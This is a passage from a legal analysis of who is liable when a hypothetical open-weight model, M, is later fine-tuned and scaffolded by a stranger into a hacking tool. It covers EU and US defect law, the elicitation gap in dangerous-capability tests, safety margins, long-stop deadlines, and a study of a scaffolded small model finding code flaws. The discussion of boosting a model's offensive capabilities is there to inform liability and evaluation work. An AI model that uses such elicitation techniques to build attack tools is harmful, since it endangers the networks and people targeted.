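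The judge let the claims against Google proceed partly because it had allegedly "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app, according to the order quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. By contrast, M's developer did not help the stranger who modified M and had never heard of them.

### When courts judge a defect

Under Article 7 of the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so bystanders count as well as users. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including several that Article 7 lists. Four of those listed matter most for M.

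| Circumstance in Article 7 | How it bears on M |
| --- | --- |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Developers can expect people to fine-tune M and build scaffolds for it. Criminal use is harder to fit in. |
| Any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release | M does not learn by itself, but other people can add to what it does. |
| Reasonably foreseeable effects of other products used with it | A scaffold is arguably such a product. |
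| The time when the product reached the market or left the maker's control | January 2027, if the developer kept no control afterwards. |

The time of release is the usual reference point for judging whether a product is defective. Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2024) calls this the "factory gate principle" and explains that for digital products the date moves later if the manufacturer keeps control, for instance through updates. A better product arriving later does not by itself make the old one defective, so M would not become defective in 2029 just because a safer model came out.

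The words about acquiring new features fit published weights badly, even though they seem written for growing capabilities. Under the recitals, people may expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer whose product can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. The European Law Institute reads this as covering products designed to learn and evolve, but M's weights stay the same until someone changes them. The factor about other products better fits a scaffold, which is separate software used with the model, but that factor covers only effects that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

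Criminal use may not count as foreseeable use, which under the recitals includes what results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Building a scaffold for M fits that description, but breaking into a hospital's computers does not, because it is predictable but unlawful. Once a court has found a product defective, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, and the recitals give the example of someone exploiting a security hole. But this rule does not settle whether being useful to criminals is itself a defect. The list in Article 7 is not exhaustive, so a court could still take criminal use into account.

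M's developer would also have two defences under Article 11. It could try to prove that the defect probably did not exist at release, or that nobody could have discovered it given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Lawyers call the second the development risk defence. Its test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance. Member states may withhold this defence by keeping existing rules that do so, or by introducing new ones for specific categories of products if the public interest justifies them.

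Both defences depend on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is "M can break into networks when someone runs it with the 2030 scaffold", it arguably arose in 2030, and nobody in 2027 could have discovered it. If the defect is "M is too easy to turn into a hacking tool", M had it at release, and a good enough test might have found it. The second description seems more accurate when a modifier needs only ordinary methods, because the scaffold then depends on abilities already in the weights. It is less convincing when the modifier supplies most of the skill through new training.

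A warning that M's abilities may grow would not be enough to protect the developer from liability, because under the recitals, information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

### Design defect and reasonable care in the United States

US law has no single equivalent of Article 7. It treats design defects, manufacturing faults and inadequate warnings separately, and the rules vary by state. Most states' rules on strict product liability follow the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of the law. According to the European Law Institute, a 1998 successor that leans more towards negligence has not won general acceptance.

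Courts commonly judge a design in one of two ways. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and in many states the victim must identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. A negligence claim depends instead on whether the developer took reasonable care.

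| Test | What the victim of harm A would try to show | Where foreseeability comes in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU defect | M lacked the safety the public could expect in January 2027 | Foreseeable uses, and foreseeable effects of other products |
| US consumer expectations | M was more dangerous than ordinary consumers would expect | Indirectly, through what consumers know |
| US risk-utility | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger | The danger must be foreseeable |
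| US negligence | The developer took too little care before release | The general kind of harm must be foreseeable |

The consumer expectations test is not much use for M, because ordinary people have no settled view about what a stranger could get out of a downloaded model after three years of work. The victim has more to argue under the risk-utility test. A version of M trained without material on attacking networks would be an alternative design, and there is good evidence that removing harmful training data helps against later fine-tuning. The developer would answer that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, so removing enough of that skill would ruin M as a coding model. Not publishing M is a poor candidate for an alternative design, because then there is no product.

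Negligence law can take up the decision to publish directly. American judges sometimes reason with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden B is less than the probability of harm P multiplied by the size of the loss L, or

B < P × L.

Suppose that a thorough test of M costs $2 million and would lead to changes that lower the chance of a $1 billion loss by half a percentage point. The expected saving is 0.005 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so a developer that skipped the test would have been careless. The formula is hard to apply because nobody could have reliably estimated P in January 2027.

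These approaches also treat testing differently. If two developers publish identical weights, one after a year of careful testing and the other after an afternoon, a court applying defect law would have little reason to distinguish between them, because it would mostly consider the product. In a negligence case, the court would consider what each developer did and could find only the second at fault. Negligence is therefore the more natural claim if the complaint about M is that its developer failed to find out how capable it could become. But the victim would also have to show that better testing would have made a difference, because a careful developer who saw the results would have altered M or withheld it.

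### The argument for a safety margin

A reasonable position between perfect prediction and no duty at all rests on three premises:

1. Developers can foresee that people will get more out of a model after its release.
2. They cannot foresee every technique that people will use.
3. A duty can cover a kind of risk even if nobody can describe the exact form it will take.

If all three are true, a developer must leave a safety margin between what the model can do in testing and the level at which it becomes dangerous, but doesn't have to predict correctly how capable the model will become.

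The first premise is well supported as a claim about the direction in which capabilities change. Large gains from post-training enhancements were public knowledge long before M's release. Eli and Joel, researchers who work on risk assessment for SaferAI, argue that any assessment of an open release should account for later enhancements, because a system's capabilities will increase as people add them.

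The size of the increase is much less predictable. Past gains have ranged from slight to tenfold, and hardly any evidence covers more than two years. A developer in 2027 could foresee that M would improve, but not whether it would reach 20 percent or 80 percent. That weakens the argument, because the developer would need a number to set a margin.

The second premise is true of techniques that nobody has invented yet. However, the stranger who modified M built a scaffold and did some light fine-tuning, and both methods were common years before 2027. The developer could have tried them itself, though not with a scaffold written by the best model of 2030. A developer can therefore use the premise to avoid liability for new methods, or for much better versions of old ones, but not for familiar methods that it neglected to use.

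The third premise has a precedent in engineering. Bridge designers do not know which lorry will be overloaded, so they must design the bridge to hold more than the expected load. Similarly, US courts in negligence cases usually require the general kind of harm to be foreseeable, but the defendant need not have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker if the general danger was well known, although many courts are reluctant to make one party pay for another's deliberate crime. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan effort by several US senators to go further and make both the makers and the users of advanced models liable for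 misuse.

The comparison with bridges is imperfect because engineers can base a sensible margin on long records of loads and failures, and AI developers have no such records. A court deciding in 2031 would know that M had reached 55 percent and would be tempted to conclude that any margin M had exceeded was obviously too small. The fair approach is to judge the margin on the evidence available in January 2027, as the EU's focus on the time of release suggests.

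A deeper objection is that capability is not a fault. A sharp knife is not defective, and the skill that lets M find a weakness in a network also lets a defender fix it. The European Law Institute points out that it is in dispute whether EU courts may weigh a product's benefits against its risks, so it is unclear how much this objection would help a developer there. The objection is a good answer to the claim that M should have been less capable in general, but a much weaker one to the claim that the developer published M without finding out how close it was to being dangerous. A developer needs some idea of a risk to decide that the benefits justify it.

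### Why a test result is a lower bound

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model did with a particular method. It cannot show that no other method would do better. Suppose T is the score the developer gets before release, and B(t) is the best score anyone could get from the same weights with the techniques known at time t and the same computing budget. Apart from errors in the test,

T ≤ B(release) ≤ B(later).

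The first inequality holds because the developer's method is one of the techniques known at release. The second holds because people keep the old techniques when they learn new ones. The total rise then splits into two parts:

B(later) − T = [B(release) − T] + [B(later) − B(release)].

The first bracket is the elicitation gap on the day of release, meaning capability that existing techniques could have brought out but the developer's test did not. The second is growth from techniques developed afterwards. M's score rose by 43 points. If the best methods of January 2027 would have raised it to 35 percent (an invented figure), then 23 of those points were elicitation gap and 20 were later growth.

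The development risk defence should not cover the first part, because a developer could have discovered it by testing harder. The defence has some force for the second part.

Test errors can break the first inequality. T may be too high because the model saw the answers during training or got lucky on a small number of tasks. But most of the common problems make T too low. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites work by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, showing that models which fail without tools or scaffolds often succeed with better elicitation. It also cites METR for the finding that elicitation can matter much more than model version. That fits METR's GPT-4 experiment only if OpenAI's post-training counts as elicitation, since METR's later additions made little difference.

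Small shortfalls in a test can add up to a large underestimate of what a model can do. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, a test falls slightly short in nine respects, such as prompts, tools and scaffold. If each shortfall cuts measured performance by 5 percent and they are independent, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent, of what the model can do. If each cuts it by 10 percent, the test captures about 39 percent. In practice the factors interact and can partly make up for one another, so the real loss may be smaller.

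The same paper gives a reason to be careful with the development risk defence. A developer might cite published studies in which models like M failed at hacking as evidence of the state of knowledge. Gringras and Salahshoor examined thousands of academic evaluations and found that the typical one used models well behind the best available at the time. Among full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only about 21 percent disclosed whether reasoning was switched on. A published failure may therefore be due mostly to how the test was set up.

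More testing narrows the elicitation gap but is not certain to close it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger telling a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang adds that Anthropic, after extensive evaluations, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. If a developer with full access to a new model cannot rule out such a risk at release, a court should not treat a low test score as proof that the model was harmless.

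### Attempts to set a margin

Forecasting would be the most direct way to choose a margin. Eli and Joel tried to estimate how fast post-training enhancements improve, using compute-equivalent gains. They got "very rough" estimates and concluded that the available data were insufficient. They recommended experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and tests of dangerous capabilities instead of general averages. Both would help in choosing M. If a scaffold adds 15 points and fine-tuning adds 20, the two together may not add 35, and neither figure is much use for choosing M if it comes from a maths test.

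A more practical option is for companies to build a margin into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They also observe that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model has not changed.

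The frameworks scored poorly, with a median of 18 percent, a high of 34 percent for Anthropic and a low of 8 percent for Cohere. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. This makes a margin very hard to set, because a margin must be measured from a fixed line, and words like "severe" do not provide one. The scores measure only what companies have promised in writing, so their actual practice could be better or worse. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, which suggests that much of the shortfall is avoidable.

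In a US negligence case, a victim could also use one company's stricter framework as evidence of what a careful developer can do. But the frameworks are so vague that it is hard to identify any common standard that M's developer fell below.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. On one set of biology questions, Zhang reports, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed model o3, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological risk, but went ahead with it.

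Testing of this kind is the best available answer to the elicitation gap, because it measures the model a hostile stranger could make rather than the one the developer intends people to use. It is hard to see how a test of open weights could count as careful without fine-tuning. But worst-case testing still relies on the techniques available at the time. Outsiders have since more than tripled gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on one harmless task by revising its scaffold, largely with ordinary program code, and a developer cannot assume that harmful tasks will never show similar gains. Worst-case testing replaces T with something close to B(release), so a developer still needs a margin for gains made after release.

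### Whether M's margin was reasonable

M's developer had a margin of 38 points between M's 12 percent at release and the concern line at 50 percent. One rough way to judge that margin is to apply the gains seen in real models. These gains are better compared as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because a 20-point gain means something different at 5 percent than at 50. M's odds at release were 12/88, or about 0.14, and would have to rise about sevenfold to reach the concern line.

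METR's changes to GPT-4 multiplied its odds of success by about 1.4, and the same multiplier would take M only to 16 percent. Fine-tuning that raised a later Qwen model from 22 to 64 percent on a coding benchmark multiplied its odds by 6.3, which would take M to 46 percent, just under the line. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's rise from about 6 to 61 percent multiplied its odds by about 24, which would take M to 77 percent. Hacking scores may not rise the way coding scores do. Still, gains large enough to take M over the line were already public in January 2027, so a margin of 38 points was not obviously safe.

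Whether the margin was reasonable depends on how the developer obtained the 12 percent. If it ran M with a basic scaffold and no fine-tuning, the margin had to cover gains from both known and future techniques. The margin was too small for that, and the developer should have known. If M scored 12 percent after the developer had fine-tuned it for hacking and tried the best available scaffolds, the margin had to cover only future techniques. The evidence from 2027 would not have made a later rise to 55 percent seem likely, so holding the developer liable for it would mean expecting perfect prediction. A more severe harm would still justify a larger margin or a lower concern line.

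The stranger's methods suggest the version of events in which the developer was less careful. The stranger added 43 points with only light fine-tuning and a scaffold, which is hard to explain if the developer had already done both well. But this is not conclusive, because the 2030 scaffold may have been far better than anything available in 2027.

Because the original weights of M still exist unchanged, a court could learn more from an experiment that is impossible for most old products. In 2031, experts could apply only the techniques that were public in January 2027 to those weights and measure M's score. A score near 55 percent would mean that the danger was discoverable at release, while one near 12 percent would support the developer's defence. The experts would have to choose the techniques without hindsight, perhaps by having a team that does not know about the stranger's scaffold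 run the test.

The same experiment would also work for harm B. If M was defective in January 2027, it was just as defective for someone it injured in March 2038 as for someone it injured in 2031, and only a separate rule about time could treat the two victims differently.

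## Laws that end liability after a fixed number of years

A product liability claim can have two deadlines. A limitation period is the time a victim has to sue, usually counted from the day of the injury or the day the victim discovers it. A statute of repose, which European lawyers call a long-stop, ends the maker's liability a fixed number of years after the product is sold or reaches the market, even if the product has not hurt anyone yet.

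The European Union's product liability directive sets two deadlines. Victims must sue within three years of the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Their right to compensation also ends ten years after the product first reached the market. The table applies both deadlines to harm A, assuming investigators take more than four years to trace the attack to M.

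| Date (invented) | Event | Three-year limitation period | Ten-year long-stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 January 2027 | The developer publishes M | Not started | Starts |
| June 2031 | Harm A | Not started, because the victim does not know the cause | About five and a half years left |
| February 2036 | Investigators identify M and its developer | Starts | Eleven months left |
| 15 January 2037 | The victim has still not sued | About two years left | Ends, and the claim ends with it |

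Texas has a similar pair of deadlines. It allows two years for personal injury claims, but it also bars product claims that start more than 15 years after the sale. A man suffered serious injuries when his 2001 Ford Explorer rolled over, and his wife sued Ford two years later, on 17 May 2016. The Texas Supreme Court gave judgment for Ford under the 15-year rule. The car was only about 13 years old when it rolled over, so the family could have sued in time.

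Other victims lose the right to sue before they are harmed. Day on Torts' *Tennessee Products Liability Statute of Repose Applied to Bar Claim*, a law blog post, describes a federal appeal over a defective car in Tennessee, where the long-stop deadline is ten years. The car's first owner had bought it more than ten years before the incident, so the deadline had already passed when the incident happened.

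### Why lawmakers set an end date

One reason for these laws is that evidence disappears. After 15 years a carmaker may have thrown away its test records, its engineers may have died, and several garages may have worked on the car. This is less of a problem for published weights, because experts in 2038 could still test an unchanged copy of M. But a negligence claim depends heavily on evidence about the developer, such as its test logs, its emails and the memories of whoever decided that a score of 12 percent was low enough, and that evidence can still disappear.

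Safety standards also change, so a jury in 2038 would find it hard to judge a 2027 release without thinking of what careful developers do in 2038. AI safety practice is changing much faster than car design, so this reason for a time limit is stronger for model weights than for most products.

Insurers want an end date because it limits how many years of claims they have to price. The Law Commission's *Product Liability* (2025), the terms of reference for a review of British law, says that a good liability regime lets insurers price the risks of new technology adequately. That would be difficult for M, because nobody in 2027 could say what people would be able to make it do in 2037.

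Businesses also have an interest in their liability ending. Without an end date, a company that sold one product in 1990 and nothing since might have to keep money in reserve for claims forever.

The US small-aircraft industry is the best-known case of lawmakers acting on these concerns. According to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), manufacturers delivered nearly 18,000 aircraft in 1979, about 2,500 in 1985 and 1,300 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, and Piper went bankrupt. Congress responded in 1994 with an 18-year limit on manufacturers' liability. *A Good Idea Stretched Too Far* (2008), a law review article, describes a recovery in sales and jobs, along with much frustration among accident victims and their lawyers. The delivery figures don't show how much of the decline was due to lawsuits.

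The main objection to a long-stop is that it can end a claim before the harm occurs. A limitation period penalises people who could have sued but waited too long. Under a ten-year long-stop, someone hurt in the eleventh year after a product's release loses their claim even though they could not have sued sooner.

Chambers similarly complains that Britain's ten-year long-stop often ends claims before injured people could reasonably have known that a defective product had hurt them. It can also prevent group claims, because many individual claims have expired by the time people talk to a lawyer.

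The objection is stronger for weights because they can become dangerous years after release. A car with a dangerous design is dangerous from the first day, and many of the people it will hurt can sue within ten years. M did not cross the concern line until 2030, so a ten-year period starting in January 2027 would include at most seven years in which M was known to be dangerous.

### How long the periods are

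When the law firm Patterson Harkavy counted them, some time before 2009, thirty-three US states and the District of Columbia had no statute of repose for products. Ten states had fixed periods of ten to fifteen years, and six had presumptions that a victim could try to rebut. North Carolina had a fixed period of only six years, which the North Carolina General Assembly replaced with twelve in *Session Law 2009-420* (2009). Other states may have changed their laws since the count.

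The table compares six laws now in force or about to apply.

| Law | Length | What starts the clock | What must happen before time runs out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU directive | 10 years, or 25 for some slow-appearing personal injuries | The product first reaches the EU market | The victim sues |
| Texas | 15 years | The defendant sells the product | The victim sues |
| Tennessee | 10 years, or one year after the product's anticipated life ends, if that is sooner | Someone first buys the product for use | The victim sues |
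| North Carolina | 12 years | Someone first buys the product for use | The victim sues |
| Washington State | The product's "useful safe life", presumed to be over after 12 years | The first buyer or lessee outside the trade receives the product | The harm occurs |
| US law on small aircraft | 18 years, counted separately for each new part | The first buyer, lessee or dealer receives the aircraft | The accident occurs |

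The rules in the last column can determine the outcome of a case. If an accident happens in the final month of the period, a victim in Texas has only weeks to sue. Under the aviation law, the same victim would still have the full ordinary limitation period.

The laws also differ in which claims they end. The EU's ten-year limit applies only to compensation claims under the directive, not to claims under national negligence law. The limit in Texas's *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* covers product claims on any legal theory, including negligence. Once the time has run out, a victim in the EU may therefore still have a claim that is harder to prove, while a victim in Texas probably has none.

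None of these laws gives a reason for the number of years it sets, and some of the numbers look like compromises. The aviation bill set a 15-year period when it was introduced as the U.S. Congress' *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1993* (1993), but became law with an 18-year period. The European Parliament's summary of the directive calls ten years "a reasonable length of time". These periods are a weak guide to how long a developer should be liable for weights.

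The exceptions to these laws matter as much as the number of years they set. Texas allows later claims for some diseases that take many years to show symptoms. According to Day on Torts' *No Exception to Products Liability Statute of Repose for Latent Disease*, a Tennessee appeals court refused to make such an exception, even though the victim argued that injuries like hers often take much longer than ten years to appear.

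### Washington's useful safe life

Washington State lets the period vary with the product. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Length of time product sellers are subject to liability* (1981), a seller avoids liability by proving that the harm occurred after the product's useful safe life, the time during which people could normally expect to use or store it safely. A ladder could therefore have a longer period than a car tyre.

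If the harm occurs more than twelve years after delivery, the court presumes that the useful safe life had ended, and the victim has to prove otherwise. Counting from M's release, the twelve years end on 15 January 2039. Both harms occur before then, so the developer would have to prove that M's useful safe life had already ended.

The developer could not argue that M had worn out, because weights do not wear out. But it could argue that M stopped being safe in 2030, when a stranger's scaffold and fine-tuning took it over the concern line, and that both harms came too late for the developer to be liable. That result would be perverse, because the faster a model became dangerous, the sooner its developer would be free of liability.

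A court would probably reject the argument, because the rule seems to be about products that age, and the original weights were the same in 2031 as in 2027. But if M's useful safe life does not end when M becomes dangerous, it is hard to say when it ends. In practice, the twelve-year presumption would probably decide most cases about weights.

Washington also withdraws the protection from a seller that intentionally misrepresents or conceals facts about its product, if doing so helped cause the harm. This exception fits AI well because the developer may be the only party that has seen its test results. If M had scored 35 percent in a private test and its developer had published only the 12 percent score, the developer should not benefit from an end date.

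### Aircraft and their parts

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* applies to aircraft with fewer than 20 passenger seats that were not flying scheduled passenger services when the accident happened. Each replacement or added part has its own 18-year liability limit. If a mechanic fits a new fuel pump to a 17-year-old aircraft and the pump causes a crash ten years later, the victims can still sue the pump's manufacturer, but the company that built the aircraft is protected because the aircraft is more than 18 years old.

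A similar rule would suit some changes to a model but not others. Some developers publish a fine-tune as a small separate file, which users load alongside the original weights. That file could have its own time limit, like the fuel pump. But a new version of the whole model may slightly change nearly all of its billions of numbers, and no expert could identify the part that caused the harm.

What counts as a part can also be unclear. AVweb's *GARA* describes a federal appeals court ruling that an aircraft's flight manual is part of the aircraft, so revising the manual may restart the 18 years. If courts treated a model's safety documentation the same way, a developer that corrected M's documentation in 2033 could face claims about the new text until 2051.

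The aviation act does not protect manufacturers against claims by people who were not aboard the aircraft. If a plane falls on a house, the people inside can sue however old the plane is, as long as they meet the ordinary deadlines. The distinction seems fair because people who board an old plane have at least some chance to consider its age, unlike people on the ground. The victims of harms A and B are like the people in the house, because they did not choose M and may never have heard of it. A long-stop for weights with the same exception would bar claims by people who chose to run an old model, but almost none by people whom someone else attacked with it.

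### Proposals for AI in Washington and London

The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), the Senate bill that would treat AI systems as products, has a limitation period but no statute of repose (a law that ends liability after a set time). Victims would have four years to sue from the day they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. Someone M injured in 2060 could sue, although to claim defective design, they would have to show that M was defective when the developer distributed it.

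The bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it. A state's long-stop would therefore probably not block a claim under the bill, though courts would have to confirm this. The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm or the developer's conduct came earlier, so it could cover models already released. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

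The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophes takes nearly the opposite approach, ending liability for open weights five years after release. For M that would be 15 January 2032, about seven months after harm A and six years before harm B. The two proposals differ on much else, but the contrast shows that even people who want developers to be liable agree little about how long liability should last.

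The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, is reviewing Britain's 1987 product liability regime. The regime has a long-stop that ends liability ten years after a product is supplied. According to the review's terms of reference, it is unclear whether the existing law covers downloaded software. The Commission will also consider whether products that companies keep updating cause difficulties for the long-stop.

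The Law Commission's consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. The Commission provisionally proposes on its project page, *Product liability*, that the law should cover software and AI systems, including downloaded ones. It would extend the long-stop to 25 years in cases of latent harm, and restart it when a producer substantially modifies a product. The Commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027, so Parliament is unlikely to change the law before 2028.

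Northern Ireland is due to adopt the EU directive sooner than Great Britain, by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. For at least a year or two, victims in Belfast and London may therefore have different deadlines for suing over the same model.

The rest of the UK faces some pressure to act faster. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework, including weak safeguards for irreversible releases and inadequate liability and redress. A long-stop for open weights concerns both of these gaps, because the length of liability matters most when nobody can undo the release.

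### When the clock starts for published weights

Statutes of repose are based on the assumption that a product enters the market once. A factory makes a car, a dealer sells it, and it is eventually scrapped. The liability period starts separately for each car, and most cars are off the road within a few decades.

Model weights differ from physical products because people can keep making new copies for as long as anyone has the file, and the last copy works as well as the first. The liability period could start when the developer first uploads the model, when someone downloads the copy that later causes harm, or when the developer uploads a new version.

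These dates can lead to different results. In a variation on the case of M, the developer publishes a lightly revised version on 1 September 2029, and the stranger downloads it on 1 March 2030. The stranger modifies this copy, and someone uses it to cause harm B in March 2038. The table does not cover whether the stranger's changes would restart the liability period.

| Start of the clock (dates invented) | End of the EU's ten years | Could the victim of harm B sue? |
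| --- | --- | --- |
| First upload, 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2037 | No |
| Upload of the revised version, 1 September 2029 | 1 September 2039 | Yes, for about a year and a half |
| The stranger's download, 1 March 2030 | 1 March 2040 | Yes, for about two years |

The wording of the EU directive makes it arguably unclear when the ten years start for model weights. They run from when "the defective product which caused the damage" reached the market, which means when someone first supplied it in the EU in the course of business, even for free. A developer would argue that M is one product, first supplied on the day of the upload, while a victim would argue that the product was the particular copy that caused the damage, just as each car is a separate product.

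The developer's reading is simpler, and courts may prefer it because everyone can look up the release date. But it would mean that if M were still on the developer's download page in 2038, someone could download it and cause harm the same day, and the developer would owe nothing under the directive. It is hard to see why a company should have that protection while it is still distributing the product.

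Counting from each download avoids this problem, but the download date can be hard to establish because identical copies have no serial numbers and people pass them on. A victim who found M on an attacker's computer might never learn when the copy left the developer's site, or whether it came from there. A compromise would be to count from the last day the developer itself offered that version. The developer could control and document that date, though copies on other people's sites would remain available.

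Several US laws are hard to apply to open weights because their time limits start with a sale or purchase, and people download open weights for free. In Texas, the period starts when the defendant sells the product, and the statute covers only sales, not leases. Under a literal reading, the period would never start for a free model, so a developer that gave its weights away would have less protection than one that sold them.

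In North Carolina, a literal reading could have the opposite effect. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Twelve years* (2009) bars claims brought more than twelve years after the initial purchase. Under a standard jury instruction in the UNC School of Government's *Products Liability* (2010), the victim has to prove that the purchase took place within that time. A victim of a free model could not prove this, because there was no purchase. Judges would probably avoid both results by counting from release or download, but neither statute specifies those dates.

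Texas lawmakers wrote a long-stop for computer products to deal with date failures around the year 2000. *Tex. Civ. Practice & Remedies Code Section 147.042* gives claimants 15 years from the defendant's sale to sue. If the product is a component that its maker sold separately, the 15 years start when the maker sold the component, even if the finished product came later. A similar rule for AI would count from the release of M's weights, even if someone built them into an application years later. But the Texas law also depends on a sale, and it deals with a fault that was expected to appear on a known date.

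Developers will often want to argue that weights are not a product, since that would defeat a strict product liability claim. But if a court agreed, developers might also lose the long-stop that protects product makers. A negligence claim could then remain possible for as long as the weights can do harm, subject only to the limitation period.

### Latent injury and latent capability

The EU directive's 25-year period applies when someone could not sue within ten years "due to the latency of a personal injury". A latent injury exists but has not shown itself, such as a cancer that develops decades after exposure to a chemical. The capability that people brought out of M in 2030 was also hidden in January 2027, so the longer period may at first seem to solve the problem of abilities that appear late.

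The exception protects people who had no chance to sue in time, so a victim of harm B, who also had no chance, could argue that it should cover them. M's dangerous potential was arguably there from the start, as the cause of a cancer is there long before the tumour.

The exception's wording counts against this argument because it requires the injury itself to be latent. The injury in March 2038 is not latent, since it happens that month and the victim may notice it the same day. The European Parliament's summary describes the exception as one for symptoms that are slow to emerge "according to medical evidence", and a scaffold is not a matter for medical evidence. The exception also covers only personal injury, so damage to property or data would fall outside it even on a generous reading.

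Anyone injured by a product in its eleventh year was unable to sue during the first ten, because the injury had not happened yet. If that were enough to qualify for the longer period, the ten-year limit would hardly ever apply to personal injury. A court is therefore very unlikely to extend the exception to cover latent capability.

The exception could still apply to some harms from AI. Suppose someone uses M in 2034 to help contaminate a water supply, and a resident who drank the water falls ill in 2045. The injury began within the ten years and stayed hidden, so the resident could sue until 15 January 2052 if M was defective and the other conditions were met. If the contamination happened in 2038 instead, the resident would probably have no claim under the directive, because even an immediate illness would have begun after the ten years ended.

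The same distinction is clearer in American exceptions for disease. In Texas, the victim must have been exposed to the product within 15 years of its first sale. In Washington, the exposure must have begun within the product's useful safe life. Both exceptions allow for a long wait between exposure and illness, but not between sale and exposure. In harm B, the long wait is between the release of the weights and the attack.

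The British proposal may be slightly broader, since the Law Commission's summary refers to "latent harm" and not only to personal injury, but harm B is not latent. The terms of reference come closer to the problem when they mention latent defects that arise in new technology after supply, for which victims may have no claim. But the commissioners raise that point when discussing what a victim must prove, separately from the length of the long-stop. A rule meant for latent capability would have to delay the start of the long-stop period until someone could reasonably have discovered the danger in the product. None of the six laws in the table above has such a rule.

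### Deadlines for harms A and B

The table gives the last date for suing under the EU directive and two of the American laws. These dates hold if M counts as a product, it was defective on release, and the fixed period starts with the first upload on 15 January 2027. They also require that American courts treat the free release as a sale, and that each victim learns immediately what happened and who developed M.

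| | EU directive | Texas | Tennessee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End of the long-stop | 15 January 2037 | 15 January 2042 | 15 January 2037 at the latest |
| Harm A, June 2031 | June 2034 | June 2033 | When the ordinary limitation period ends, or 15 January 2037 if that is sooner |
| Harm B, March 2038 | No claim, because time ran out 14 months before the harm | March 2040 | No claim, because time ran out at least 14 months before the harm |

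For harm A, the limitation period matters more than the long-stop. A victim who acts promptly can sue under all three laws, unless Tennessee's shorter alternative applies. Europe gives victims a year longer to sue than Texas does, even though Europe's long-stop ends five years earlier.

For harm B, whether the victim has a product liability claim depends on the long-stop. The victim in Texas has two years to sue, while the victims in the EU and Tennessee have no product liability claim. The EU victim could still try to prove negligence under national law if the national deadline allowed it, but would have to rely on evidence more than eleven years old.

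Tennessee's statute could even bar the claim for harm A. As quoted in a decision from the Tennessee Courts, it ends liability one year after a product's anticipated life if that comes before the ten years end. Suppose M's developer had announced on release that it expected people to use M for two years. If a court accepted this as M's anticipated life, the deadline would be 15 January 2030, perhaps before the stranger had built the scaffold. The victim would argue that weights last indefinitely and that a developer should not be able to shorten its liability with an announcement. The statute's wording does not settle this dispute.

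A single attack using M in March 2038 could injure people in Houston and Memphis, and only those in Houston might be able to sue. Suing in another state might not help the people in Memphis. In the Tennessee car case, the owner's lawyers sued in Michigan, the manufacturer's home state, but the federal appeals court still applied Tennessee's ten-year limit.

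## When a later change makes someone else responsible

If someone sues M's developer over harm A or harm B, the developer's obvious defense is that it published a model that scored 12 percent on the dangerous-capability test, and a stranger turned it into a system that scored 55 percent. This defense combines a factual claim, that the extra capability came from the stranger, with a legal claim, that whoever adds the capability takes over the responsibility.

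### Whose capability it is

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what a model contributes to a hacking tool from what the surrounding software does. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine security flaws, each of a different type, and some harmless code that looked suspicious. Then they used a very small open-weight model, with 1.2 billion weights, to look for the flaws.

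In the full set-up, several copies of the model searched the code in different roles, with a lot of help. Pattern-matching rules flagged risky lines. A fuzzer, which feeds a program malformed input until something breaks, started from inputs the researchers wrote by hand. Another standard tool detected the resulting memory errors. The whole system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop.

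The researchers then switched off the handcrafted parts and kept the same model and target. The model now had to produce inputs that crashed the program, and it failed for all nine flaws. It found two under a more generous rule that counted a flaw as found if the model pointed to the right line.

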